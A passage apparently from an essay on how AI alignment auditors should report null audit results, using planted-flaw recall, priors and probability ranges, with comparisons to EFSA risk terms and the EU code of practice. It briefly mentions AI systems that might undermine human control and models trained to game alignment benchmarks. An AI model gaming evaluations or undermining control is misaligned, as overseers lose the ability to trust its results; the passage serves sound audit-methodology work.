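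EFSA allows verbal terms but gives each one a numerical range. "Very unlikely" means 5–10%, "extremely unlikely" means 1–5% and "almost impossible" means 0–1%. The auditor's best estimate of 2.3% would count as "extremely unlikely", though the range of 0.5% to 5.3% extends into the terms on either side. A shared scale like this would let outsiders compare Anthropic's ratings from one report to the next.

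Food safety has advantages over AI auditing, such as long experience with toxicity studies and established ways of measuring exposure. But EFSA's scientists also have to rely on expert judgement when data are scarce, and the guidance permits approximate probabilities and simple bounds such as "less than 5%". An auditor with 15 planted flaws could also use judgement to give an approximate probability or a simple bound.

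The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is less strict about format. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can do so in words alone. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their assessments, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities. When they explain why they consider the risk acceptable, they must describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

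That last requirement closely matches the final sentence of the model paragraph. The code does not specifically require a measure of recall, and the safety margin is harder to justify without one. A developer could follow the code and still report a null result without saying how often its methods miss real problems.

### The objection of false precision

Many researchers would object that a figure such as 2.3% looks more accurate than it is. The prior is a judgement, the planted flaws may be unlike natural ones, and the calculation leaves out mistakes that nobody has thought of. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught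 a model to game them.

To address part of this objection, the auditor should round the figure to "about 2%" and always give the range with it. But someone who avoids numbers and calls the risk "low" has also made assumptions about the prior and the recall, and readers can't examine them. If the auditor writes down a prior of 10%, a critic can object that it should be 20% and see that the conclusion would change.

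A more serious worry is that people will forget the uncertainty the number leaves out. The recall interval reflects only the uncertainty from having few planted flaws. With thousands of them, it would shrink to almost nothing, even if none resembled natural flaws. That is a good reason to report the planted-to-natural gap as a separate calculation, as the model paragraph does, instead of widening the interval by an arbitrary amount.

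Publishing these figures can also give developers a reason to inflate them. A developer could raise recall, for example, by planting flaws that are easier to find. An outside group could reduce this risk by choosing the flaws and keeping them secret until the audit is over.

If nobody has tested the pipeline on flaws that resemble the one in question, the auditor does not know its recall and has no sound basis for estimating the probability that the flaw is present. With a prior of 10%, that probability after a null result could be anything from almost zero to slightly more than 10%. The auditor should report that the search found nothing and that its recall is unknown, and the developer should not count the result as a reason to release the model.
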